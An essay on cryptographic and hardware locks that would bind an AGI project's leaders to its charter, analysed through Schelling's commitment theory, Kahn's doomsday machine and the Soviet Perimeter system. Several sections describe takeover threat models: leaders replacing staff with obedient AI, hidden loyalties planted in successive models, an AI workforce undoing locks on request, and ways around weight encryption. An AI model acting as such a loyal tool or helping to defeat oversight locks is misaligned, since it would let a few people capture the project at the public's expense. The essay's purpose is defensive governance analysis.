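# Irreversible technical commitment devices for enforcing an AGI project's governance rules

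## What a technical commitment device is and whom it is meant to bind

A commitment device is an arrangement by which someone removes or penalises one of their own future options. For example, a saver might open an account that charges for early withdrawals. A technical commitment device, or technical lock, does this with cryptography or hardware, so that the restriction does not depend on anyone's obedience. Researchers have proposed such locks for AGI projects, which are private, national or international organisations that develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work). Such a project may have a charter, a set of founding rules that set out who may decide what. A charter most needs to restrain the project's leaders, who are also best placed to ignore it.

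Suppose a project's charter bars it from deploying any model above a set level of capability without an outside board's consent. A new model passes that level, the board withholds consent because it wants more testing, and the chief executive decides to deploy anyway. Ordinary commercial pressure could lead to such a decision. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) describes a chief executive with customers waiting and a growing shortfall in the quarter's revenue, and asks who could insist on a delay over that person's objection.

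### The same order under a written rule and under a lock

If the charter is only a written rule, the board can go to court, and a judge could forbid the launch if someone with the right to sue learns of it in time. That right can be narrow. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, and Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year beforehand and throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' shareholding vehicle have their own enforcement rights. Public penalties tend to arrive after the launch. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety plan, which California law obliges it to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that fines could run into millions of dollars if an investigation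 confirmed the allegation, but a company with billions in revenue can absorb fines of that size.

Staff are a stronger obstacle. Engineers have to load the model onto servers, open access to it and keep it running, and they can refuse, resign or talk to the press. But they do not always use this leverage in the charter's favour. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode did not test a safety veto. It did show that the board's formal power could not survive the opposition of the workforce. Reputation,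 the remaining brake, failed in the same week for a similar reason, because the investors whose good opinion mattered wanted Altman to stay.

A technical lock can act on an AI project's model weights or its compute. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the AI. Compute is the project's chips and the data centres that house them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a secret number, called the key, can read it. A digital signature is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check that the key's holder approved exactly that message, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge a signature.

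When training ends, the system encrypts the weights and leaves no readable copy outside protected hardware. The chips that serve customers decrypt the weights only if they receive a release order that names that exact model and carries the board's signature. If the chief executive orders a release without that signature, the weights stay encrypted and customers can't use the model, even if engineers are willing to carry out the order. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version of this called "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Developers can train and test the model as they like, but they need a key from an oversight body to run it outside approved settings.

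The same paper concedes that model locking does not prevent misuse within the developer after training. In the example, a chief executive who cannot sell the model could still use it for private ends. Other ways around the lock include a copy taken before encryption, a second data centre with ordinary chips, a new training run, and pressure on board members to sign.

### Why leaders may stop needing their staff

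Among the checks that hold a chief executive to a written rule, advanced AI most directly threatens the staff's ability to refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited rulers throughout history. AI that surpassed top human experts would let a leader replace these people with systems loyal to that leader alone. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain.

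Inside an AGI project, the process would begin when AI systems take over the researchers' work. Today many employees need the most capable models for their jobs, so many people know what those models can do. After that, this reason for wide access would disappear. Senior leaders might be the only people left with unrestricted use, and a chief executive could demand to work without monitoring, citing productivity or legal risk. The executive could then tell the AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without any colleague knowing, and those models could pass it on to the generation after.

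In the deployment case, the engineer who would have refused to release the model is no longer there. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction, after management rejects further ethical limits as bad for productivity. It is unclear whether a breach of the charter counts as illegal, and when the law is unclear, such a system might side with the person giving the order.

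The worst outcome of this process is leadership capture, in which the people at the top, or someone who controls them, use the project for their own ends, in violation of its charter. Rival companies and governments can reverse a capture unless the project has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability so large that no outside party could stop its leaders. A lock therefore has to be in place, and sound, before the project gains such a lead. AI that capable would also be good at finding flaws in the lock.

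The paper's argument applies only if AI becomes far more capable than it was in April 2025, and the paper acknowledges broad disagreement about when, or whether, that will happen. It also predicts pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders, so obedience to one person is not the default. It grants that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that other powerful parties would resist the removal of some, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. This reasoning favors installing commitment devices early, while the project still needs people who can make them a condition of their work.

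### Four questions to ask of any device

Technical commitment devices vary widely in how much they restrain a project's leaders, depending on whom they bind, who can undo them, how difficult or expensive undoing them would be, and whether outsiders can see that they are in place.

Most security measures in AI companies bind people below the senior executives. In a post on securing frontier models, Anthropic recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access ask a coworker for it, giving a reason and a time limit. This defends well against a thief or a rogue engineer, but the chief executive can instruct both coworkers. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat and wants security that holds against them too.

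A demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security shows that whom a commitment device binds depends on who holds which role. In the demonstration, a "custodian" owns a valuable AI model, and a "borrower" runs it on their own machines without being able to read the weights. The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs approved code on data the machine's owner is not meant to see. This setup binds the borrower but not the custodian. To enforce a charter, the project's own leadership would have to be the borrower, with an outside body as the custodian.

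The charter may name a board as the body that can undo the device, but whoever can update the software on the chips can change what the chips accept, and so has a power that the charter does not mention. Giving that power to an outsider may only move the danger. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), on controls built into AI chips, argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over them, and that steps such as remote throttling or revoking a licence should need the approval of several parties.

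Undoing a lock may require money or time, or expose the attempt to outsiders. A leader who cannot open the encrypted weights can train the model again, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. That expense would deter most executives trying to make up one quarter's missed revenue, but it would deter nobody seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could expect to recover any amount. A lock that relies on expense therefore protects best against ordinary commercial temptation and worst against leadership capture. The risk of exposure may be a stronger deterrent if retraining takes months and uses so much compute that outsiders notice in time to act.

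Visibility matters because a promise changes other people's behavior only if they can tell that it is binding, a point the economist Thomas Schelling made central to the theory of commitment. It also guards against devices that exist only on paper. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact" and calls for tests under independent observation. Hardware can help through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which code it is running, which outsiders can check remotely.

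### Degrees of irreversibility

Few locks are strictly irreversible. The chief executive could defeat the weakest ones alone, by tampering with chips one at a time or paying to repeat the training run, but doing so would take time or money and risk discovery.

A stronger kind of lock opens only when a quorum of key holders, any k of n, act together. With five holders and a threshold of three, the chief executive needs three consents, and cryptographic methods can keep any one person from holding the whole key. The same quorum can serve as an amendment path, the procedure for changing the lock's rule when it turns out to be wrong. How much the quorum restrains the chief executive depends on who the holders are, since an executive who can appoint and dismiss three of the five can open the lock at will. Anthropic's trust raises a similar problem without cryptography. Anthropic's founders helped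 choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The most extreme commitment devices are locks that nobody can undo. If a project encrypts a model's weights and destroys every copy of the key, the model is permanently lost, even if the decision was a mistake. But a project that keeps its data, code and compute can still train a successor, so the lock binds it less than it seems to.

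For a charter, the useful standard of irreversibility depends on who can undo the commitment. A lock that the outside board can open is irreversible enough if the chief executive cannot open it, even with the help of everyone under their command.

### What AGI projects have in place

As of mid-November 2026, there was no public evidence that any AGI project had bound its top leadership with a technical lock. The checks that the leading companies have disclosed are legal and organisational, and each relies on a person choosing to act.

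The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI accompanied the company's conversion into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside profit. Under it, Stokel-Walker reports, a safety committee of the controlling non-profit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and that Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, gives most weight to a term requiring directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. These powers are substantial, but the chief executive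 or a delegate ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and employees would have to carry out any halt the committee ordered.

Anthropic's trust has the right to elect four of seven directors, but as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on risk. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rival systems already pose much of the danger. Anthropic (2023) has revised the policy several times, and in April 2026 it added a clause that lets the trust request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. KSL's *Who controls powerful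 AI?* quotes the company's prospectus, which presents parts of the wider structure as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". An irreversible lock would deliberately give up some of that flexibility.

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. That should help outsiders see what goes on, but it does not give them a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Some project may have installed a lock without telling anyone. Such a lock might still stop a chief executive who tried to break the rules, but staff, rivals and governments could not plan around a restraint they did not know about.

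## Why giving up an option can make a promise believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people often get poor terms from others because they remain free to change their minds, and that they can get better terms by visibly destroying that freedom. This gives a leader a reason to give up the power to break a charter. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide. He then saw it at work repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations under the Marshall Plan.

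His first example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher, so the seller has no reason to believe him when he calls $16,000 his final offer. The buyer can make the offer believable through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller knows about the bet, the choice is to sell for $16,000 or not to sell to him at all. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing.

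Being unable to do something can also protect people from threats. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs warning that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock. A robber gains little by threatening someone who cannot open the door. Likewise, a chief executive who cannot single-handedly release the model weights is a less useful target for a blackmailer or an overbearing government.

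### Burnt bridges, threats and promises

A well-known example of self-commitment is the general who burns the bridge behind his own army. Schelling explains the reasoning in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. An enemy who expects the army to run will keep advancing, and if the enemy won't stop, the general may well run. Once the bridge is gone, the army can only fight, so the enemy has to decide whether advancing is worth a guaranteed fight. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack. When he attacked a hill himself, he left its defenders a way to retreat.

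A general who burns a bridge makes an unconditional commitment to a course of action, whatever the enemy does. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) distinguishes this from a threat, which commits someone to a response that depends on what another person does. The person making the threat would prefer not to carry it out, so you will ignore someone who threatens to blow up the whole room if you don't close the window, unless they have somehow left themselves no choice. A doomsday machine is the extreme case, because it would retaliate without any human decision.

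A promise, in Schelling's usage, is a commitment that the other party welcomes and can enforce or waive. Companies benefit from having the right to be sued, because people will lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could sue it. A kidnapper who wants to free his victim has no similar way to secure a promise. The victim may gladly offer to keep silent, but neither of them can find a way to make the offer binding. Threats and promises often have to go together. A government that wants spies to give themselves up must threaten relentless pursuit and also promise immunity, since pursuit alone gives them no reason to come forward.

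A charter lock is mainly a promise by the leader not to turn the project to private ends.

### A leader, some backers and a lock

Suppose the leader of an AGI project asks a group of backers to lend it chips. If the backers stay out, the project makes slow progress and each side gets a payoff of 2, in arbitrary units. If they lend, the project succeeds, and the leader can either share control and proceeds as the charter requires, which gives each side 5, or seize control, which gives the leader 9 and the backers nothing.

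The leader makes the last decision, once the chips are in place, and seizes control because that yields 9 while sharing yields 5. The backers can predict this, so they expect 0 from lending and 2 from staying out, and they stay out. Both sides end up with 2, although both would prefer 5. The leader may sincerely intend to share, but saying so does not help, because a leader who intended to seize control would say the same thing.

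Now suppose the leader installs a lock. Installing it lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and breaking it would lower the payoff by a further c, through lost money, time or added risk. The 1 is lost either way, so it doesn't affect the choice between sharing and breaking the lock. Sharing leaves the leader with 4 and breaking the lock leaves 8 − c, so the leader will share if c is more than 4.

| Outcome | Leader | Backers |
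|---|---|---|
| Backers stay out, no lock | 2 | 2 |
| Backers lend, no lock, leader shares | 5 | 5 |
| Backers lend, no lock, leader seizes control | 9 | 0 |
| Backers stay out, lock installed | 1 | 2 |
| Backers lend, lock installed, leader shares | 4 | 5 |
| Backers lend, leader breaks the lock | 8 − c | 0 |

Suppose the penalty for breaking the lock, c, is 6. Breaking it would leave the leader with 2, so the leader shares. The backers foresee this and lend, and the leader ends with 4 instead of the 2 it would have without a lock. A lock that is slightly too weak is worse than none. If c is 3, the leader would get 5 by breaking the lock and 4 by sharing, so the backers don't lend and the leader has wasted the installation cost. Schelling found the same kind of threshold in one of his games, where a commitment works only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. A smaller penalty is a loss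 that the player has no reason to accept.

As AI becomes more capable, control of the project becomes more valuable. Suppose the prize for seizing it rises from 9 to 50, while sharing still gives the leader 5. To deter a seizure, the leader's loss from breaking the lock, c, must exceed the difference between the prize and the leader's fair share, which is now 45. With the earlier lock, where c = 6, the leader would get 43 by seizing control and 4 by sharing. When the lock is installed, nobody knows how large the prize will become, and it may have no clear upper limit if the project gains a decisive strategic advantage.

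The backers' willingness to lend is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the lock holds against a prize of 9 but not against 50, and the backers think the prize will grow to 50 with probability p. Lending brings them 5 × (1 − p) on average and staying out brings 2, so they lend if p is below 60%. The game leaves out the payoffs of people outside it who would live with a captured project, and they might reasonably want p to be far smaller.

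Some leaders would share control out of conviction even without a lock. The backers cannot tell these leaders from the others, but they do not need to if the lock is sound.

### Conditions for the argument to hold

Other parties have to be able to see the commitment and check later whether the leader kept it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced larger allotments of aid for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. As Schelling points out, the agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had added to or subtracted from them, and the plan was not convincing. He concluded that commitments should attach to visible acts, even if those acts matter little in themselves. It may be necessary to punish carrying a weapon instead of using it, and two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to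 make the island useless. By the same reasoning, a charter lock that limits how many chips a model can run on is easier to check than one that forbids "misuse".

People can see a commitment without believing it. Schelling imagined a society where everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so a buyer can fix a price just by saying them. If only the members of one sect share the belief, only they can commit themselves, because nobody trusts the oath from anyone else. Attestation has a similar limit. It will convince people who trust the chip's manufacturer, but a rival government may not trust that manufacturer.

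A promise is also less believable when its terms leave room for judgement. If a lock applies to "dangerous" models, the leader will later argue that the model in question is not dangerous. According to Schelling, deterrence usually fails because someone saw an option that the government had neglected to close off.

The penalty for reversing the commitment must be as large as the game shows, and a firm commitment will hold even when it turns out to be a mistake. The commitment must also be hard to renegotiate. Schelling acknowledged that the house bet is weak here, because the seller can find the third party, offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if refused. So the bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal. Betting with many people would help, since the seller would have to reach them all, and so would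 betting with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

If several key holders can open a lock together, they are the third party. If any three can open it, c is at most the total needed to pay the three who would accept the least. With a prize of 50, the leader could offer each of the three almost 15 and still do better than by sharing.

One answer is to give the keys to the backers, who would lose if the leader broke the promise. This works when the prize is 9, because a seizure would leave less to divide than the 10 that the two sides share under the charter, so no bribe could make both better off. When the prize is 50, the leader could pay the backers 20 and keep 30, and both would prefer to open the lock at everyone else's expense. A charter meant to protect the public therefore needs some key holders who would lose from a seizure and whom the leader could not compensate.

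### When outsiders see the lock imperfectly

Schelling's examples assume that the other side sees the commitment clearly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. In the seizure game, suppose the backers inspect the project before lending, and the inspection is right 99 times in 100. If they are certain that the leader has installed the lock, they will treat any report of a missing lock as an error and lend anyway. But then the leader can skip the lock, save the cost of installing it and seize control, so the backers' certainty would be unjustified. If each side has to follow one definite plan, the only stable outcome is that the leader doesn't install the lock and the backers don't lend.

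*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on that restriction to definite plans, or pure strategies. If both sides can randomize, the seizure game has another solution, in which the leader installs the lock about 98.5% of the time. The backers always lend when the inspection finds a lock, and lend about 28% of the time when it doesn't. Because the lock is now occasionally missing, a report of no lock is evidence that it isn't there. The leader gets 3.98 on average, almost the full 4 that a perfectly visible lock would bring. The bad outcome is also still possible, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one people will reach.

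Real backers also have doubts that do not come from deliberate unpredictability. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* considers a leader who knows something the follower does not, which is closer to an AGI project's position. Backers who are unsure whether the leader is trustworthy have good reason to take a bad report seriously. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, each with a signal of different quality. Among experienced players, the experimenters found no support for his prediction. Laboratory games are very different from negotiations over data centres, but the experiment gives some reason to think that imperfect evidence of a commitment can still influence people.

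The cost of checking causes a separate problem. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013), a small cost of observing the leader makes the results of many standard games the same as if nobody could observe the leader at all. Backers who feel sure of the lock will not pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no need to install it. Unpredictability again helps in the seizure game. If a check costs 0.1, there is a solution in which the backers check five times in seven and otherwise lend without checking, while the leader installs the lock 95% of the time.

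Backers can also bind themselves, before any inspection, to refuse the loan after every bad report, even one they suspect is an error. With the 99% inspection, the leader can then expect 3.97 from installing the lock and 2.07 from leaving it out, and will install it. The drawback is that one honest project in a hundred loses its loan. The example suggests that inexpensive, routine attestation is more useful if the backers have decided in advance what they will do when it fails.

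### Whether the authors of a charter bind themselves

In the seizure game, the lock restrains the person who installs it, but real charters may not work that way. Writers on constitutions have often compared them to the ropes of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster applied the comparison to politics in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His later book, *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), describes how widespread the idea is and quotes an early version from Spinoza, who wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet the kings had no power to repeal an established law.

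By then Elster had come to doubt the comparison. A society is not one person who plans today and feels tempted tomorrow, and people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities. He partly credited his change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people only try to restrain others. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) returned to the question, asking whether legislatures that write constitutions are restricting themselves or restricting others to enlarge their own freedom of action.

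Founders of an AGI project could do the same by installing a lock that restrains the next chief executive while keeping enough of the keys among themselves to open it. A backer who fears the founders is no safer, because the founders' payoff from seizing control is still 9. The lock may even help the founders, since a successor or a reforming board could not use it to overrule them. Backers therefore need to check whether the lock restrains the people who chose it.

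Leaders sometimes bind themselves for their own advantage. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* gives the example of governments that commit to repaying loans and so can borrow at low interest rates, which would be hard to get without that commitment. This is similar to the seizure game, with money in place of chips.

### Where the burnt bridge is a poor guide

A burnt bridge prevents retreat without anyone's cooperation, but a constitution has no such physical barrier. *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article, asks what could bind a whole political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would respect limits that obstruct immediate goals. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Myerson (2009) argues that it is not enough to say the state enforces agreements, because something must also hold its officials to their duties. His answer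 is that high officials keep their privileges only while others recognise them as the rightful holders of their offices. People can withhold that recognition from officials who break the rules, because someone else could hold the office instead.

This restraint fails when the leader no longer needs anyone's recognition. Myerson illustrates the problem with a game in which each player can gain 20 by turning on the other, who then loses 30. If they play only twice, neither can believably promise to cooperate in the second round, because nothing that follows could reward or punish them. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a similar position, because backers, staff and courts would have nothing left to withhold. Schelling recommended dividing large bargains into small instalments, so that neither side risks more than one at a time. Backers could lend their chips this way,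 but the method protects them only while the leader still wants the next instalment.

A general can make a promise to fight believable by burning the bridge behind his army. The bridge has to stay down for only one battle, and the enemy can see that it is down. A technical lock on an AGI project may have to last for years, and the leader it binds may command the people who understand it best. If those people can undo the lock, the leader gives up very little by accepting it, like a general who burns a bridge but has the builders and time to replace it.

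In the game, c can fall after the backers have lent their chips. Suppose breaking the lock would at first cost the leader 60, because the engineers who built it would refuse to help and the leader would have to find others. The prize is only 50, so the lock holds. Later the leader replaces those engineers with obedient AI systems, and the cost falls to 10. The leader can now break the lock and keep far more than the charter allows. Backers who expected this from the start would not lend, even if the lock was strong when they inspected it.

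Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, ordered his sailors to ignore anything he shouted, and had them block their ears. The ropes held because the crew could not hear him. An obedient AI workforce would be like a crew that untied him on request, because it could undo a project's commitments when its leaders asked.

One possible remedy is to give someone else control of the lock. Schelling describes a player who does better by irreversibly handing a decision to a third party with different interests, because the third party will do what the player would not. For a charter, this means the people who build and maintain the lock should not depend on the leader for pay, careers or legal protection. How hard the lock would be to break would then depend on the outsiders' loyalty and competence, and on whether the leader could rebuild whatever it protects without their help.

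## Doomsday devices and automatic penalties

Giving outside guardians control of a lock works only while they resist a leader's bribes, threats and persuasion. An automatic penalty avoids this weakness because a machine detects the breach and carries out the punishment, even if everyone involved would by then prefer to cancel it. Nuclear strategists studied such machines around 1960, and their objections apply to several penalties that an AGI project might write into its charter.

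### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an imaginary "doomsday machine" in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and in an article from the same year, *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*. In his scenario, the United States could spend $10 billion to build a device able to destroy the earth, bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device and kill the attackers along with everyone else. Kahn was not recommending this. In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a 2014 reprint of the book's account, the editors explain that he was attacking the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant, total and unstoppable.

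Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the machine would probably beat any real weapon on everything except control. An attacker could hardly destroy it before it went off, because the triggering signal would travel faster than an explosion's shock wave. Pity or fear would not stop a computer from setting it off. Even simple-minded people could understand what the machine would do, and it would probably cost little compared with existing weapons budgets. It would have so few parts that its makers could see where trouble might start. Kahn thought an accident was less likely than with missiles and bombers on alert, but still too likely to accept.

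The machine fails on control because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and nobody could stop it. Giving human decision makers the trigger would not make it acceptable, since no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. Kahn thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack than build the machine. In two years of briefings, he found that almost everyone rejected it except some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who he thought cared too much about making deterrence as effective as possible. People who design charter locks could easily make the same mistake.

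Kahn's "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry" machine resembles a charter more closely. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act, and the computer would blow up the world at any violation. Kahn predicted that the Soviets would rush to publish their own code, and that each code would begin by forbidding the other side's machine. Even without a rival code, nobody could clearly define every kind of provocation, and the first difference in interpretation would end the world. A rule that an AI model be erased after any "dangerous" deployment would invite the same kind of dispute.

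### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling showed how someone could threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. This usually does not work, because people who say only that they *may* act admit that they still have the choice, and the other side can guess that they would rather not. Such a threat works when the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control.

Schelling imagined a small box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and each spin has a known probability of starting a total war. The owner sets it running, proves to the Soviets that he cannot stop it, and tells them it will run until they meet his demands. A box certain to go off at once would be useless, because the other side would have no time to comply.

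A small risk also gives the other side a reason to hurry. Schelling's example is a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of delay, which he compares to inflicting 1% of the damage every week. The cumulative risk is about 4% after four weeks and 41% after a year. A month without disaster does not discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If the threatener has misjudged an opponent who cannot stop in time, a one-in-twenty risk of war still leaves both sides a 95% chance of avoiding it.

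Kahn's objection still has force here, because a spin that goes wrong does as much damage as his machine. Schelling used the box as a simplified picture of what governments were already doing, such as sending troops into a small conflict that might grow. An AGI project could copy it with chips that had a 1% chance of erasing a model's key each week a breach continued. Leaders who had broken a rule by mistake would then have time to reverse course.

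### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter, that somewhat resembled Kahn's machine. It went into service in 1985. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* traces it to Soviet leaders' fear of "decapitation", an American missile strike that could kill them within minutes. Many Western accounts call it the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic.

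In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the main steps of the Soviet launch procedure from an incomplete record. In peacetime the equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system raised an alarm, an officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which did not launch any weapons itself but allowed launch orders to pass through the system.

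The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to give the launch order, but only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that the country had lost its leadership and the general staff's central command post. Perimeter's special missiles could then transmit the order directly to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

How much freedom the reserve post would have had is unknown. Soviet documents show that planners in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which leaders would switch on in a period of danger while notifying the adversary. According to Podvig, the idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation before any launch.

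Perimeter could have deterred an attack only if the United States knew about it. American planners would have had less reason to try to kill the Soviet leaders if they knew that Soviet missiles would launch even after the leaders were dead. But the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, so Perimeter could not have this effect. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirised this mistake with a doomsday machine that the Soviets switch on before announcing it. Even an announcement might not have been enough, since there was considerable scepticism in the West about the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

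Perimeter could still reassure Soviet leaders while it was secret. Leaders who expected retaliation even if they were killed had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. A secret penalty in an AGI project might reassure the board in a similar way.

### Penalties an AGI project could build in

A project could store the only key to its encrypted model weights in protected chips that delete it when they detect a breach, such as an attempt to run the model on more chips than the charter allows. The leaders would lose the model, but so would innocent customers, staff and backers. A hospital that relied on the model might suffer more than a chief executive who still had the code and data to train another.

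An automatic erasure doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out, so leaders would believe the threat if they trusted the sensors. But the people who would have to approve the device would lose the model if it were triggered, so they would probably ask for a way to cancel the erasure. A leader could then avoid the penalty by persuading whoever had the power to cancel it.

Erasure also creates a risk of blackmail. An employee or a foreign spy who could fake a breach could demand money not to do it. The chief executive could even threaten to break the rule unless the board relaxed it. If the public would lose more from the erasure than the executive would, the board might well give in.

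A dead-man's switch acts when someone stops doing something. In an AGI project, it might shut down the data centres unless an outside body sent a signed approval every week. Some proposals would similarly give AI chips operating permissions that lapse unless renewed. A shutdown would harm the project and its users but leave the model intact.

An outside body that disapproved of the project's conduct would only have to withhold its weekly renewal, which is easier than ordering something destroyed. Withholding it still takes resolve when millions of people depend on the service, and after years of routine renewals the approvers may hardly look at what they are signing. They could also demand jobs, contracts or policy concessions in return for renewing, and a criminal who captured the approver or blocked the signal could extort the project in the same way.

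The most direct arrangement is a kill switch, held by a government, a court or another outside party, that erases or disables the model on command. The holder can consider circumstances that no sensor could measure, but must be willing to use the switch. If the holder also relies on the model, a chief executive can reasonably doubt that the holder would use it. For example, a government whose tax offices and hospitals depended on the model would hesitate to disable it over a late safety report.

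Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, studies this difficulty from the blackmailer's side and lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. The holder of a kill switch could use the respectable ones, for example by depositing money that it would lose if it failed to act on a confirmed breach. But once the project believes that the holder will press the switch, the holder can also demand things unrelated to the charter.

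Designers can reduce this risk by making the switch work only when the chips have confirmed a breach. The holder could then not threaten a project that kept the rules, but also could not act against a breach that the chips failed to detect. Designers can also split the switch among several holders. A blackmailer would then need the cooperation of other holders, but so would an honest holder trying to stop a breach.

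### The arithmetic of false triggers

An automatic device can also impose its penalty when no breach has occurred. If it has a 1% chance of a false trigger each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and over twenty years it is 18.2%. A project with five such devices, each failing independently, has a 39.5% chance of at least one false trigger in ten years. To keep the ten-year risk from a single device below 1%, its makers would need a yearly rate of about 0.1%, which they could not confirm with a year or two of testing.

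A dead-man's switch can trigger by mistake whenever an approval is due. If illness, a lost key or a network fault stops one weekly approval in a thousand from arriving, the data centres have a 5% chance of an accidental shutdown each year and a 41% chance over ten years. If the switch waits for two missed approvals in a row, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.05%, provided that the failures are independent. They often won't be, because a flood or a war could cut off the approver for a month.

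Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Their procedure relied on several separate conditions being met and on people who could doubt what the instruments showed. In September 1983 the satellite part of the early-warning system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm to be false and told the higher command centre. Under the procedure Podvig describes, the leaders would normally have waited for actual explosions before ordering a launch, although the usual account credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war.

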